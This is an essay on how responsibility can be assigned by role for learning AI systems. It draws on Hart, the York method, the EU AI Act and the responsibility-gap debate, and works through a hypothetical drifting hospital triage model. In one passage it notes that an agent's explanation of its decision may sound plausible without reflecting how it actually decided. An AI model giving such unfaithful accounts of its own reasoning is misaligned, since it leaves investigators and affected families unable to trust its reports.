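# Challenges in assigning responsibility by role for autonomous learning systems, including the problem of many hands

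## Assigning responsibility by role, and what a learning system changes

Assigning responsibility by role means deciding who answers for what according to the positions people hold. A role is a recognised position in an organisation or other social arrangement, such as developer, operator or ship's captain, that carries duties and powers. Organisations have long divided work and blame this way. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers now try to assign responsibility in the same way for learning systems, which are machines that take their behaviour from data or experience rather than from a programmer's complete instructions. But a learning system can do harm that nobody intended or expected, which raises the question of whether knowing who held which role settles who is responsible.

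When conventional software fails, an investigator can hope to find the faulty line of code and the person who wrote it. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) names two features that set learning systems apart. Developers give the system a goal without specifying how to reach it, so they are less certain of its outputs than they would be with conventional code. People also increasingly hand decisions over to such systems, so an odd output can take effect before anyone has looked at it. Some systems also keep learning after deployment. Sony's robot dog AIBO, an example in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), adapts its walk to the shape of its owner's house. In such a system, the harmful behaviour may not have existed when the developer last tested the system.

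In a hypothetical hospital, the emergency department uses a triage model, a program that scores how urgently each new patient needs a doctor. A developer trained the model on patient records bought from a data supplier, and an integrator connected it to the hospital's record system. The hospital decided to buy the model and let it keep learning from the hospital's records. A triage nurse sees each score and sets the order of the queue. Over some months the model drifts. Patients with low scores wait longer and get fewer tests, so their records contain fewer diagnoses of serious illness, and the model learns from those records to score similar patients even lower. One evening a woman with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, gets a low score. The nurse leaves her in the queue and she dies. Everyone did roughly what their contract or job description required, and nobody intended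 or noticed the change in the model.

### Four senses of "responsible"

People who argue about that death may be using "responsible" in different senses. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart separated four of them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer reprints and examines in her chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. This is role-responsibility, the duties a person has because of their role. On his last voyage he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, which is causal responsibility. He blamed the winter storms, and a storm can also be responsible in this sense. Rumour had it that he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. Hart calls this capacity-responsibility, which an early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's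 *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains as the ability to understand what the relevant norms require, reason about those requirements, and control one's conduct accordingly. Finally, the courts found the captain responsible for his negligence and for the loss of life and property, and Hart adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths. These are the legal and moral forms of liability-responsibility.

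Hart used "role" loosely. If two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role-responsibility. But a soldier whose officer tells him to present arms has a duty, though hardly a responsibility. Hart's best guess was that responsibilities are the larger duties, those that define an area needing care over a long period. The triage nurse's job fits this well, since she has a whole queue to look after and a score is only one of the things she considers.

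Boxer takes the idea much further, arguing that "moral agent" is itself a role, which every normal adult holds for life and which makes them responsible for their own actions and character. This seems to make roles less useful for assigning responsibility. If being an adult counts as a role, every duty is a role duty, and asking who held which role no longer helps narrow down who is responsible. It is better to accept that some duties of ordinary care bind people whatever their position. Porter and colleagues allow for this, since they hold that a person can deserve blame for falling short of a general standard of care and respect, even where nobody had attached the specific duty to that person's role.

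### Duties before, judgement after

Role-responsibility is mostly forward-looking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* calls this prospective responsibility and gives the example of a doctor, who is responsible for prescribing the right drugs, and a patient, who is responsible for taking them correctly. Retrospective responsibility is a judgement made after the event. When people say that the captain was responsible for the shipwreck, they single out the captain as the person who ought to answer for it, without denying that it had other causes.

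In Hart's story, the man who had the duty also broke it, and the ship went down. The nurse in the hospital had a duty to put the sickest patients first, but it is far from obvious that she broke it by trusting a score that had worked well for her for a year.

Most philosophers hold a person morally responsible for an outcome only if at least three conditions are met, which the later version (2012) of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry sets out. The person must have causally contributed to the outcome, with some control over it; they must have known, or been able to consider, what their action might lead to; and they must have been free to act otherwise. In the hospital, all five parties made a causal contribution, but it is less clear that they met the other two conditions. The data supplier could not have known how the model would change in a hospital it had never seen. The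 developer knew that models can drift, but not that this one had. The nurse was formally free to overrule the score, but much less free in practice with forty people waiting. Difficulties like these led the philosopher Andreas Matthias to argue in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap, in which someone seems to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions. These difficulties are even harder to resolve because of the problem of many hands, Dennis Thompson's name for the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for what many people brought about.

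If learning systems create a responsibility gap, it lies in moral responsibility after the harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that the gap cannot be in causal responsibility, since people build these systems, or in role-responsibility. Developers keep their duties when a system's decisions become hard to predict. If anything, the duties grow, because a developer who cannot say what the system will decide has more reason to think beforehand about what could go wrong. It remains an open question how much of this forward-looking duty carries over to moral judgement after the harm.

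The chapter holds that role-responsibility always comes with moral responsibility, at least in the sense that someone who has not done their duty adequately becomes a candidate for disapproval or punishment. Porter and colleagues, by contrast, argue that having had the duty is necessary but not sufficient for moral accountability, because the person must also meet conditions of control and knowledge. The hospital case supports their view. Suppose the integrator had a contractual duty to watch for drift, but the hospital never gave it access to patient outcomes. The integrator did not do what its role required, yet blaming it would be unfair. We can use a duty to decide whom to question first, but we must still establish whether they are to blame.

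Being questioned matters in itself, even when it doesn't lead to blame. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, John Gardner (2008) objects that Hart's scheme relies too heavily on blame and punishment. For Gardner, the basic kind of responsibility is the ability to answer for oneself by offering a justification or an excuse. The developer in the hospital case could owe the woman's family an explanation even if it had a good excuse.

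### Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O

Porter and colleagues put these distinctions into one formula: "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O." A may be an individual, an institution or an AI system. "Responsible" takes one of four senses, adapted from Hart: causal, role, legal liability and moral. They leave mental capacity off the list because they assume the people involved have it. O may be a decision, action or omission by a human or a machine, or a consequence such as a death. Not every combination makes sense. An AI system can cause things and have tasks, but on their view it cannot have legal duties or be liable, because no legal system treats it as a legal person. They also hold that it cannot have moral duties or be morally responsible, because it is not a voluntary actor and cannot choose to do otherwise.

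The formula is useful because it breaks the question "Who is responsible for the woman's death?", which is too big to answer, into smaller questions whose answers may differ. Was the developer role-responsible for limiting how far the model could change? Is the hospital legally liable for the death? Is the nurse morally responsible for not looking at the patient again?

Porter and colleagues imagine a ship that, unlike Hart's, has no captain or anyone else aboard. It loses contact with its operator on shore and switches to its automatic collision-avoidance system. Because salt has caked on its cameras, the system fails to recognise another vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die. In Porter and colleagues' model of the case, six parties had legal duties to prevent something in the chain of events, among them the owner, the company that provided the communications link and the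 manufacturer of the sensors. None of the six had a role equivalent to that of Hart's captain.

### What a role-based theory claims

On a role-based theory, people's responsibilities for a system come wholly or mainly from the duties of the roles they hold, and a judgement after harm starts from whether each person met those duties. Role ethics is a broader, related theory. *Toward a Role Ethical Theory of Right Action* (2018) defines it as the view that social roles largely determine the duties or virtues of social life. People can assign responsibility by role without accepting role ethics in full. For example, someone can think that the duty not to harm strangers comes from no role and still use roles to divide the work of avoiding that harm.

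Philosophers have offered several explanations of how a role could morally bind the person who holds it, since a job description does not by itself create a moral duty.

The simplest basis for assigning responsibility by role is that a person accepted the role. R.S. Downie, in *Social Roles and Moral Responsibility* (1964), analysed responsibility through three models based on social roles, which *Role-Related Responsibilities* (2008), an essay on a philosophy blog, reconstructs. One can judge the role itself, for example by calling the job of torturer in a secret prison evil, or how well a person carries it out, or the decision to take it on. On the last of these, Downie holds that whoever accepts a role is as responsible for what it demands as if they had created it, and that "in any case he can resign or refuse to obey orders." This leaves little room for the excuse of only doing one's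 job.

Michael Hardimon thought that acceptance could not fully explain role obligations. He defined a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role, with its content fixed by the role's function and its force coming from the role. He opposed what he called the standard view, on which people acquire the obligations of a job by signing on for it, and obligations that nobody signed on for are doubtful at best. Simmons (2000), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, replied that the standard view, suitably restated, is true. The dispute matters in practice for the hospital. Acceptance explains the nurse's duties, since she trained for the post and took it, but it explains much less about the data supplier, which signed a sales contract with the developer and may never have heard of this hospital or its patients.

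Social function also explains duties further up the chain. Moreau, in *Morality and Role Obligations*, describes how institutions make general duties specific. Everyone has some duty to help others, and a tax system converts part of it into a particular sum that each person owes. A hospital similarly turns the general duty to help the sick into the duty of a particular nurse at a particular desk tonight. Moreau adds that a role can create a duty by giving its holder power over people. A commanding officer knows the mission and the enemy's strength, and her soldiers must obey her, so she has a special duty to care for their safety. She cannot delegate that duty, and it does not lapse altogether if the war turns out to be unjust. By the same reasoning, whoever controls the updates of a triage model has duties towards the patients it ranks, whether or not any contract mentions those duties.

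Reasonable reliance is another ground for these duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* lists the other party's expectations among their proposed sources, and *Role-Related Responsibilities* argues that even humdrum job duties gain moral weight when others depend on them. *Promises Practices and Reciprocity* (2014) helps to explain why a breach wrongs a particular person as well as breaking a rule. People who take part in a cooperative practice contribute to it as well as benefit from it, and their contribution gives them a claim to its benefits. A patient who describes her symptoms honestly and waits her turn has done her part. She can reasonably rely on somebody having checked that the scores still make sense, but not on the model never being wrong.

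*Identification, Meaning, and the Normativity of Social Roles* argues that a person who identifies with a role has a weighty reason to do its duties, because doing so gives her life meaning and self-determination. That may well be true of nurses, but it is hard to see how it could apply to an integrator's legal department.

No single ground covers all five parties, but a role-based theory only needs each duty on the list to have some ground. For the parties furthest from the patient, that will usually be function or reliance. Their roles are also the vaguest. Downie compared roles to musical scores, some of which specify every note and nuance while others give only a bass line for the performer to fill in. Nursing is close to a full score, but "integrator of a model that keeps learning" is a bass line at most, so its holder has to work out much of the duty from the role's purpose.

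### Why the approach attracts people

One attraction of assigning responsibility by role is that people can know who is responsible in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case from the computing ethicist Donald Gotterbarn, who complained that his profession thought about responsibility only when it needed someone to blame. A programmer was assigned to write code to move an X-ray device up and down a pole, and he did so without considering that a patient might be underneath. A technician later set the device to table height, and it crushed a patient to death. Gotterbarn wanted practitioners to treat such contingencies as part of their job from the start, whatever the law required. But how much a role helps depends on how it is described. The programmer did his duty if his role was to make the device go to the set height, but he failed if it was to make the device safe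 to move.

The other attraction is that nobody has to find a single culprit. The philosopher John Ladd observed that one person's responsibility does not rule out anyone else's. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to the supply chain. Users know best what they will use a system for but may not know about weaknesses introduced earlier, and no one party controls the whole chain. Giving one party every duty therefore makes it liable for things it could neither know nor control. The European Union's AI Act already divides duties in part. Organisations that deploy high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority for it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) approves of rules that give each party in the chain the share of responsibility it can bear, but objects that they stop at the model instead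 of tracing its judgement back through the many people whose decisions formed it. In the hospital, that objection points to the data supplier, whose records lie behind the model's first score.

These advantages depend on how carefully someone assigns responsibility. The process takes seven steps, and early mistakes affect the later steps. For example, nobody can fairly blame the nurse at the end if the hospital never gave her the means to do her job.

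1. List the roles, including those of parties the hospital never dealt with directly.
2. State the duties of each role, in terms that still apply when nobody can predict what the model will do.
3. Equip the holders. A nurse who is supposed to catch wrong scores needs time, information and the authority to overrule them.
4. Check the total. Five parties can each do their part and still leave a dying woman in the queue.
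5. Cover what is missing, for instance by making someone compare the scores with what later happened to the patients.
6. Test the result for fairness, asking who wrote the roles and whether any of them puts the blame on a person with little control.
7. Settle what follows harm. The party that owes the family an explanation may not be the one that deserves blame, and neither may be the one that should pay.

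## Listing who holds which role

A list of roles for the hospital's triage model could start with the data supplier, the developer, the integrator, the hospital and the nurse. Whoever draws it up has to decide whether to list organisations, people or posts. The hospital bought the model, but a procurement manager signed for it, someone in the IT department switched on continued learning, and perhaps nobody looked after the model afterwards. If the list names only the hospital, readers can't tell whether anyone was looking after the model. Listing only people also causes problems, because the list goes out of date whenever somebody changes jobs and has no place for decisions a committee took together. It is safer to enter the organisation and, under it, the post that covers each task. This does not settle whether an organisation can be responsible in its own right.

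Legal titles can be a poor guide to who does what. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* uses "deployer" for the company that adapts a model to a particular use, which in the hospital case is the integrator. The EU AI Act uses it for the organisation that uses the finished system, which is the hospital. Two people could both write "the deployer watches for drift" and mean different organisations. So the list should begin with tasks and then add legal roles, which affect who can be fined or sued.

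The list also has to stop somewhere. The data supplier's records came from other hospitals, where clerks typed in the diagnoses, and the developer probably used free software written by hundreds of volunteers. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) concede that nobody could document every decision that might affect safety in such a chain. Their method starts from what people use when the system is running and works backwards.

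### The York method

The method turns Porter and colleagues' formula, "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", into a diagram and puts an asterisk on any occurrence that belongs to a machine. The diagram also shows resources, which are things that people or systems produce and others use, such as a dataset, a software library or a warning.

Labelled arrows connect these elements. The label on an arrow from an actor to an occurrence gives the kind of responsibility, such as a task, a legal duty or a moral obligation. Other arrows show that one actor uses a resource, is subordinate to another actor or acts in another's place. The "uses" arrows are the most helpful for a learning system because they show how a fault can pass between people who have never met. In the hospital, the nurse uses the score from a model that the developer trained using the supplier's records.

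A team of engineers, lawyers, safety specialists and people who know the work lists the main actors, then the tasks and resources involved in daily operation, and then the development roles behind them. The team next checks each task against a set of guidewords, a technique borrowed from hazard studies of industrial plants. A task could be insufficient, misassigned, overloaded, duplicated, missing, badly timed or incorrect. For the triage model, "missing" would flag the task of comparing scores with later diagnoses, which had no actor, and "overloaded" would flag the nurse.

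After an accident, the analysts can relabel the arrows to show who caused what, who deserves blame and who is liable. Ryan and colleagues do this for a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. The software kept reclassifying the pedestrian, and each time it lost the information about the pedestrian's path, so it could not predict a collision properly and its warning came late. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was distracted.

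Ryan and colleagues list eight findings about the accident and count seven as causal factors. Four of the seven concern Uber's self-driving division, which analysed the risks poorly, deactivated an automated braking system, did too little to monitor the driver's attention and lacked a safety culture. Yet only the driver pleaded guilty to a crime, endangerment. Prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the victim's family out of court. The diagram connects the driver's late reaction to the late warning, and the late warning to the poor risk analysis. The criminal case alone would not show these connections.

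Listing an organisation as a single entry also hides differences in responsibility among its members, as the Tempe diagram shows. Ryan and colleagues had no public information on who did what inside Uber, so their diagram shows the whole division as one actor. They hold it morally responsible for the weak safety culture, but only causally responsible for the poor risk analysis, which may not have been voluntary because of the pressure to deliver. That pressure might excuse an engineer who was afraid to speak up, but it is a much weaker excuse for the managers who discouraged engineers from speaking. A diagram with separate entries for engineers and managers could have treated them differently.

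Their other example is a program they were developing themselves to predict whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high or low risk of complications, such as a heart attack, in the next six months. The training data came from many clinics over many years, and the team could not trace the staff who had entered it. The team put these staff in the diagram as one group of unknown size and gave the developer the task of checking the data's quality. It is sensible to stop tracing people when nobody can identify or reach them, and to give somebody further down the chain the task of checking what they supplied.

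Going through the guidewords also led the team to add the task of checking the software tools for bugs. But many other remedies fell to the clinician, who was to talk to the patient, look at the program's explanation and put clinical expertise first. Ryan and colleagues worry that this could overload clinicians and leave them blamed for other people's faults.

The evidence for the method is still limited. The analysts of the Tempe case already knew the investigators' findings when they started, and those in the diabetes case were building the program they analyzed. Validation so far has consisted mostly of expert and peer review, and nobody has yet shown that such a diagram prevents accidents. The Tempe model also omits the pedestrian, on the grounds that a pedestrian had no task there. A list for the hospital should include the patient because other people owe her duties, even though she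 has few of her own.

### Contributors with no recognised role

Some contributors have no recognised role, which is a difficulty for a theory that assigns responsibility through roles. The EU AI Act shows how this happens. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act also recognises importers, distributors, product manufacturers and providers' authorised representatives, and calls all of these "operators".

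In the hospital case, the developer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The nurse has no separate role, since she uses the model under the hospital's authority. The integrator could be a provider, a distributor or neither, depending on what it changed and whose name is on the product. The data supplier has none of these roles. Even the recognised roles have unclear boundaries. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the words "have an AI system developed" leave open how much control a customer must have over outsourced work to count as a provider. A hospital that commissioned its own triage model could not be sure whether it was the provider.

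The omissions matter more for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Much of what an agent can do depends on outside tools, such as a searchable database or a payment service. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that the companies that supply these tools often count neither as providers of AI systems nor as providers of general-purpose models, the broadly capable models on which many agents run. Suppose a triage agent looked up each patient's medication in an outside database and received an old record. The company that ran the database would have contributed to the harm without holding any of the Act's main roles.

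The Act partly covers such companies. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies it with tools, components or services must agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. But the agreement is there to help the provider comply, and it gives the patient no claim of her own. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that contracts alone will get information to the people who need it.

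The duties for high-risk systems also do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Until the duties apply, anyone relying on the Act alone would have a list of roles with few of the intended duties attached.

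A role-based theory can survive this objection because statutes are only one source of roles. The hospital can give the database company a role by contract, with a duty to report errors and outages. It can't do the same for a volunteer who put code online years ago and has never heard of the hospital. The duty to check that code should fall on whoever chose to use it. The volunteer would still be to blame for knowingly hiding a dangerous flaw, but that follows from the ordinary duty of care, not from a role.

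### When roles change hands

Even a complete list goes out of date, because customers can take over part of a developer's work. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, makes a "substantial modification" to it, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider then loses that role. It must normally give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. If it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, it doesn't have to provide any of this, and the new provider can be left without the documents it needs to perform the role.

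The hospital may have become a provider by letting the triage model learn from its records. That depends on whether the learning counts as a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the legal requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a think tank on regulation, explains that continued learning does not count if the provider planned for it and it stays within the limits that the provider assessed. Under those conditions, the hospital would remain a deployer. If the hospital fed the model records of a kind that the developer had never considered, it might have become the provider without realising. The developer might not know either, since CERRE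 finds no direct duty on the new provider to tell the old one.

General-purpose models have a different test. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider only by significantly changing its capabilities, its generality or the large-scale risks it poses. According to another law firm, Freshfields, the European Commission assumes a significant change when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. That is fairly easy to check, but it measures the computing power used rather than the effect on the model. A hospital could make a model much worse at recognising sepsis with far less computing power, so its own list of roles needs a more sensitive test.

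People can also change a system's role by using it. In one of CERRE's examples, a company gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant, and some people in human resources start using it to compare job candidates. The company may now have a recruitment tool that nobody decided to deploy. The triage nurse's influence is even less visible. Each time she follows a low score, she affects the records the model learns from. She is helping to train the model, but calling her one of its makers would be misleading, because she does not know she is training it and cannot avoid doing so. The list should record her contribution and give the duty to check its effects to whoever decided that the model should learn from her work.

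A system can become unsafe even when nobody has changed it. CERRE describes a hospital in which one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first program's vendor improves its accuracy for elderly patients, in an update planned and declared in advance. The ward program was validated on the old estimates, so its performance may get worse. Both vendors' roles are unchanged, but someone now needs to retest the ward program, and both vendors may think that isn't their job.

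Agents make the list harder to keep because they can pass work to other agents while running, so nobody can name all the helpers in advance. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) considers whether records would let an investigator reconstruct a decision. Systems that follow fixed rules supply, by design, five of the six kinds of information Solozobov thinks an investigator needs. Agentic systems supply none in full, partly because decisions and evidence are scattered among several agents. He reached these results by analysing how such systems are built, not by testing working systems, but they suggest that a list of roles for agents is of little use without a log of who delegated what.

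Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, traces responsibility through such a chain by holding anyone who accepts another party's output and acts on it responsible for doing so. The language model is responsible for how it responds to a prompt, the company that assembled the agent for acting on the response, and the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent. This rule has the advantage of covering helpers that nobody knew about beforehand. Strictly applied, however, it pushes responsibility towards the last person in the chain, who in the hospital would be the nurse, although Burgess allows that negligence elsewhere can shift the balance of blame. The rule is therefore more useful for deciding who must be on the list than for deciding whom to blame. Whoever allowed the agent to delegate should also have a role, with a duty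 to limit which helpers the agent can use.

CERRE suggests sorting changes by whether they affect the model, the system around it, its safeguards or the organisation of the work. Adapted to a list of roles, this gives several reasons to revise it:

- Someone retrains or replaces the model, or lets it learn from a new source of data.
- The system gains a tool, a permission or a purpose, including a purpose that users adopted without asking anyone.
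- Someone changes a safeguard or an alarm threshold, or the person who was watching it leaves.
- Another system that supplies its inputs changes.

None of these would have caught the drift in the triage model once it was running, because the scores changed gradually and nobody did anything new. CERRE proposes periodically reassessing whether many small updates add up to a substantial one, though it warns of the extra cost. The hospital similarly needs a fixed date for reviewing the list, and an earlier review if the pattern of scores shifts noticeably.

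### Can the system itself hold a role?

A system that can do tasks and even delegate them might seem to deserve a role of its own. Daniela Vacek made a case for this in *Responsible artificial intelligence?* (2025). John Sullins had already used the example of a robot nurse in 2006 to argue that if a robot fills a caring role, and people can make sense of its behaviour only by supposing that it has a duty to its patients, they can regard it as having that responsibility. The idea is more plausible for role-responsibility than for blame, because a triage nurse's role comes with a standard for doing the job well, and people can judge a machine by that standard without first deciding whether it has a mind.

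But having a standard for judging performance does not mean that anyone can answer for a failure or compensate the victim. In an experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business, and later added a second AI agent as its "CEO". When the system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. People could fault the "CEO" for doing its job badly, but they could not have made it repay the money.

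An agent built on a language model can at least produce an explanation when asked, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that the explanation may sound plausible without necessarily reflecting how the system reached its decision. The woman's family would need a person who could find out what had happened and vouch for the account.

Burgess imagines that society might treat agents first as artefacts, then as minors and eventually as responsible individuals. The middle stage supports the objection, because recognising that a child did something wrong doesn't remove the need for a responsible adult. A legislature could require a fund to pay for the damage a system does, but some person or company would have to finance it and would then need to be on the list.

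Ryan and colleagues' notation already assigns tasks to the machine without treating it as someone who can answer for them. The hospital can likewise list the model as scoring patients, provided that the same line names a person who answers for the scoring.

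## Stating duties when the system's conduct cannot be foreseen

Once the hospital's list names a person who answers for the triage model's scores, someone has to write down that person's duties. This is fairly easy for an ordinary machine, because the manufacturer knows what the machine does and can say so in the instructions. But nobody could have written an instruction about the low score given to the woman with sepsis, because nobody knew the model would produce it. Andreas Matthias based his 2004 argument for the responsibility gap on this difficulty. His argument is a serious challenge to a role-based theory because he starts by accepting that roles normally settle who is responsible.

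### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias describes how people usually divide responsibility for a machine between two roles. The manufacturer sets out in the operating manual what the machine will do in normal use. This passes control to the operator, who can now predict the machine's behavior and decide how to use it. The operator accepts responsibility for the results by switching the machine on. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. The manual can be unwritten. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, people blame the manufacturer, because everyone understands that candles don't normally explode.

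His case that this scheme fails for learning machines has six steps:

1. A person is justly responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which means that she knows the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual gives the operator control over everything it describes, and the manufacturer answers for any departure from it.
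3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules in response to its surroundings, so the manufacturer can't list in advance what it will do and the operator can't predict it.
4. Often nobody can supervise the machine closely enough to make up for this, because it is faster than people, has better information or works where there is no expert.
5. So there is a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to be justly responsible.
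6. Society won't give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work, and so it must find some way to deal with the gap.

Matthias gives two versions of an accident on Mars. In the first, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle by radio through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. In the second, the vehicle steers itself. It films the ground it covers, stores the pictures with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses them to choose its route. When this vehicle falls into a hole, the operator can say that she gave no command. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on pictures it had collected after landing.

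His other main example is a lift system that learns by trial and error where to send idle lifts. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum. But the system can get there only by trying things out and making some mistakes, so a programmer who ruled out every mistake would also stop it from learning.

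Nobody is responsible for either of the two Mars accidents, yet Matthias treats the first as ordinary bad luck and the second as a threat to morality and law. The best reason for treating them differently is that learning machines will regularly produce accidents like the second. But people can plan for accidents that happen regularly, which suggests that someone has more control than he allows.

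### What exactly nobody foresaw

Matthias's examples run together three situations:

- Conduct is *unforeseen in fact* when nobody thought of it, although someone in their position could have.
- It is *unforeseeable in detail* when people can tell that something of the sort will happen, but not when, where or to whom.
- It is *unforeseeable in kind* when nobody, with the knowledge of the time, could have thought of that sort of harm at all.

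The conduct of the lift and the Mars vehicle is unforeseeable only in detail. Anyone who builds a lift that learns by trial and error knows that somebody will wait too long. Matthias also imagines an advanced AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that discovers it can save battery power by galloping and then runs into a small child. He asks whether this was unforeseeable. The gallop may have been, but a manufacturer that lets a toy choose its own speed in a family home can anticipate collisions, so the injury was foreseeable even if nobody foresaw it. His conclusion that nobody is responsible depends on conduct that is unforeseeable in kind, and none of his examples clearly involves such conduct.

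*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021), a thesis that preceded the York method, gives a harder example. A care home uses robots that help residents stand up, adjusting their pressure and speed to each person. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot wrench his shoulders and wrists. Although no engineer would have thought of the lawnmower, any engineer could have foreseen that a lifting robot might pull too hard, and a fixed limit on its force would have protected the resident whatever the cause.

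This suggests that a "kind" of harm should be described in a way that tells somebody which precaution to take. "Harm to a resident" is too broad because it makes everything foreseeable, while "injury caused by a lawnmower and an odd request" is so narrow that almost nothing would be. By that standard, the death in the hospital was foreseeable in kind, although nobody could have foreseen which patient would die or on which evening. The developer knew that models can drift, and comparing scores with what later happened to patients is a known precaution.

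### Duties that concern risk

Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, states the objection in terms of roles. Some writers hold military commanders responsible for autonomous weapons, but in other cases nobody has a relevant role-responsibility, as when a self-driving car makes an error its developers could not reasonably have predicted.

The objection works only if the developers' duty was to prevent that particular error. Many jobs carry duties about risk instead. A lifeguard doesn't know which swimmer will get into difficulty, or how, but still has to watch the water. For the triage model, duties of this sort could be to:

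- test the model before use, and again after each change, on past patients whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed;
- limit the damage it can do, for example by blocking any update that moves the scores too far, or by treating dangerously low blood pressure as urgent whatever the score;
- monitor what happens to patients after they are scored;
- stop the learning, or go back to the last tested version, when results cross a line set in advance;
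- report failures to everyone who uses the model or depends on it.

None of these duties requires anyone to foresee a particular score, and an investigator can check afterwards whether the person performed them. Matthias comes close to this reply in a note on the lift, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is the main point for a role-based theory. He also discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, whose programmer has made it assume cancer whenever it is in doubt. The programmer can't say which image the program will misread, but has chosen to risk false alarms rather than missed tumours, and can be asked to defend that choice.

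Donald Gotterbarn, who told the story of the X-ray device, called such duties "positive responsibility", a term he took from John Ladd. It is the obligation to consider the consequences of one's work for other people and to reduce the harm one can foresee, whether or not anyone will be held to account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gotterbarn thought that his profession's habit of looking only for someone to blame encouraged excuses, such as that the developer was far from the user or was one member of a large team.

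The extent of this obligation is less clear. The encyclopedia discusses whether mobile phone manufacturers should have anticipated the use of their phones in roadside bombs. One answer, which it takes from Martin, is that a company is responsible for the ethical implications of its product in the setting for which it chose to sell it. The developer that sold the triage model to emergency departments should therefore know that patients with low scores tend to get fewer tests, and should ask what the model will learn from that. If the hospital started using the scores to set staff bonuses, the hospital itself would have to examine the risks.

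Duties to find things out also affect when ignorance is an excuse. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) follow the usual view that people can deserve blame for what they should have known as well as for what they knew. They compare such cases to a drunk driver, who could not control the car properly when he crashed but could have decided earlier not to drive. They add that the person to blame need not be the one who directly caused the harm. In their example, a machine injures a factory worker because the safety officers and managers never put certain safety measures in place. The staff running the machine have an excuse, and the officers and managers are indirectly to blame.

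A role settles what its holder should have known. The nurse did not know that the model had drifted, and this excuses her because finding out was not her job. It would not excuse a safety manager whose job was to compare scores with outcomes and who never did. But we can trace blame back to an earlier failure only if it was a failure to guard against the kind of harm that later occurred. The drunk driver meets this condition because he knew that drunk people crash. Where nobody could have known what to look for, there may be no earlier fault.

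Gong (2025) proposes that when nobody seems responsible, responsibility should go mainly to people who earlier chose voluntarily to use their control in a way that left the situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally. This rightly assigns responsibility to whoever decided to let the model keep learning, rather than to the nurse. The condition about benefit is harder to defend. Expected benefit seems a better reason to make someone pay compensation than to blame them, since a manager who switched on continued learning purely for the patients' sake, and then had nobody check it, would be just as much at fault as one who hoped for a promotion.

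### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

If duties can concern risk, it may be better to look for dangerous systems than for cases where no one is responsible. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) therefore proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with that of a control gap. According to their later paper, a control gap exists when a system's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A triage model lacks this ability, so people have to design the model and the conditions in which it works so that it behaves as if it had the ability.

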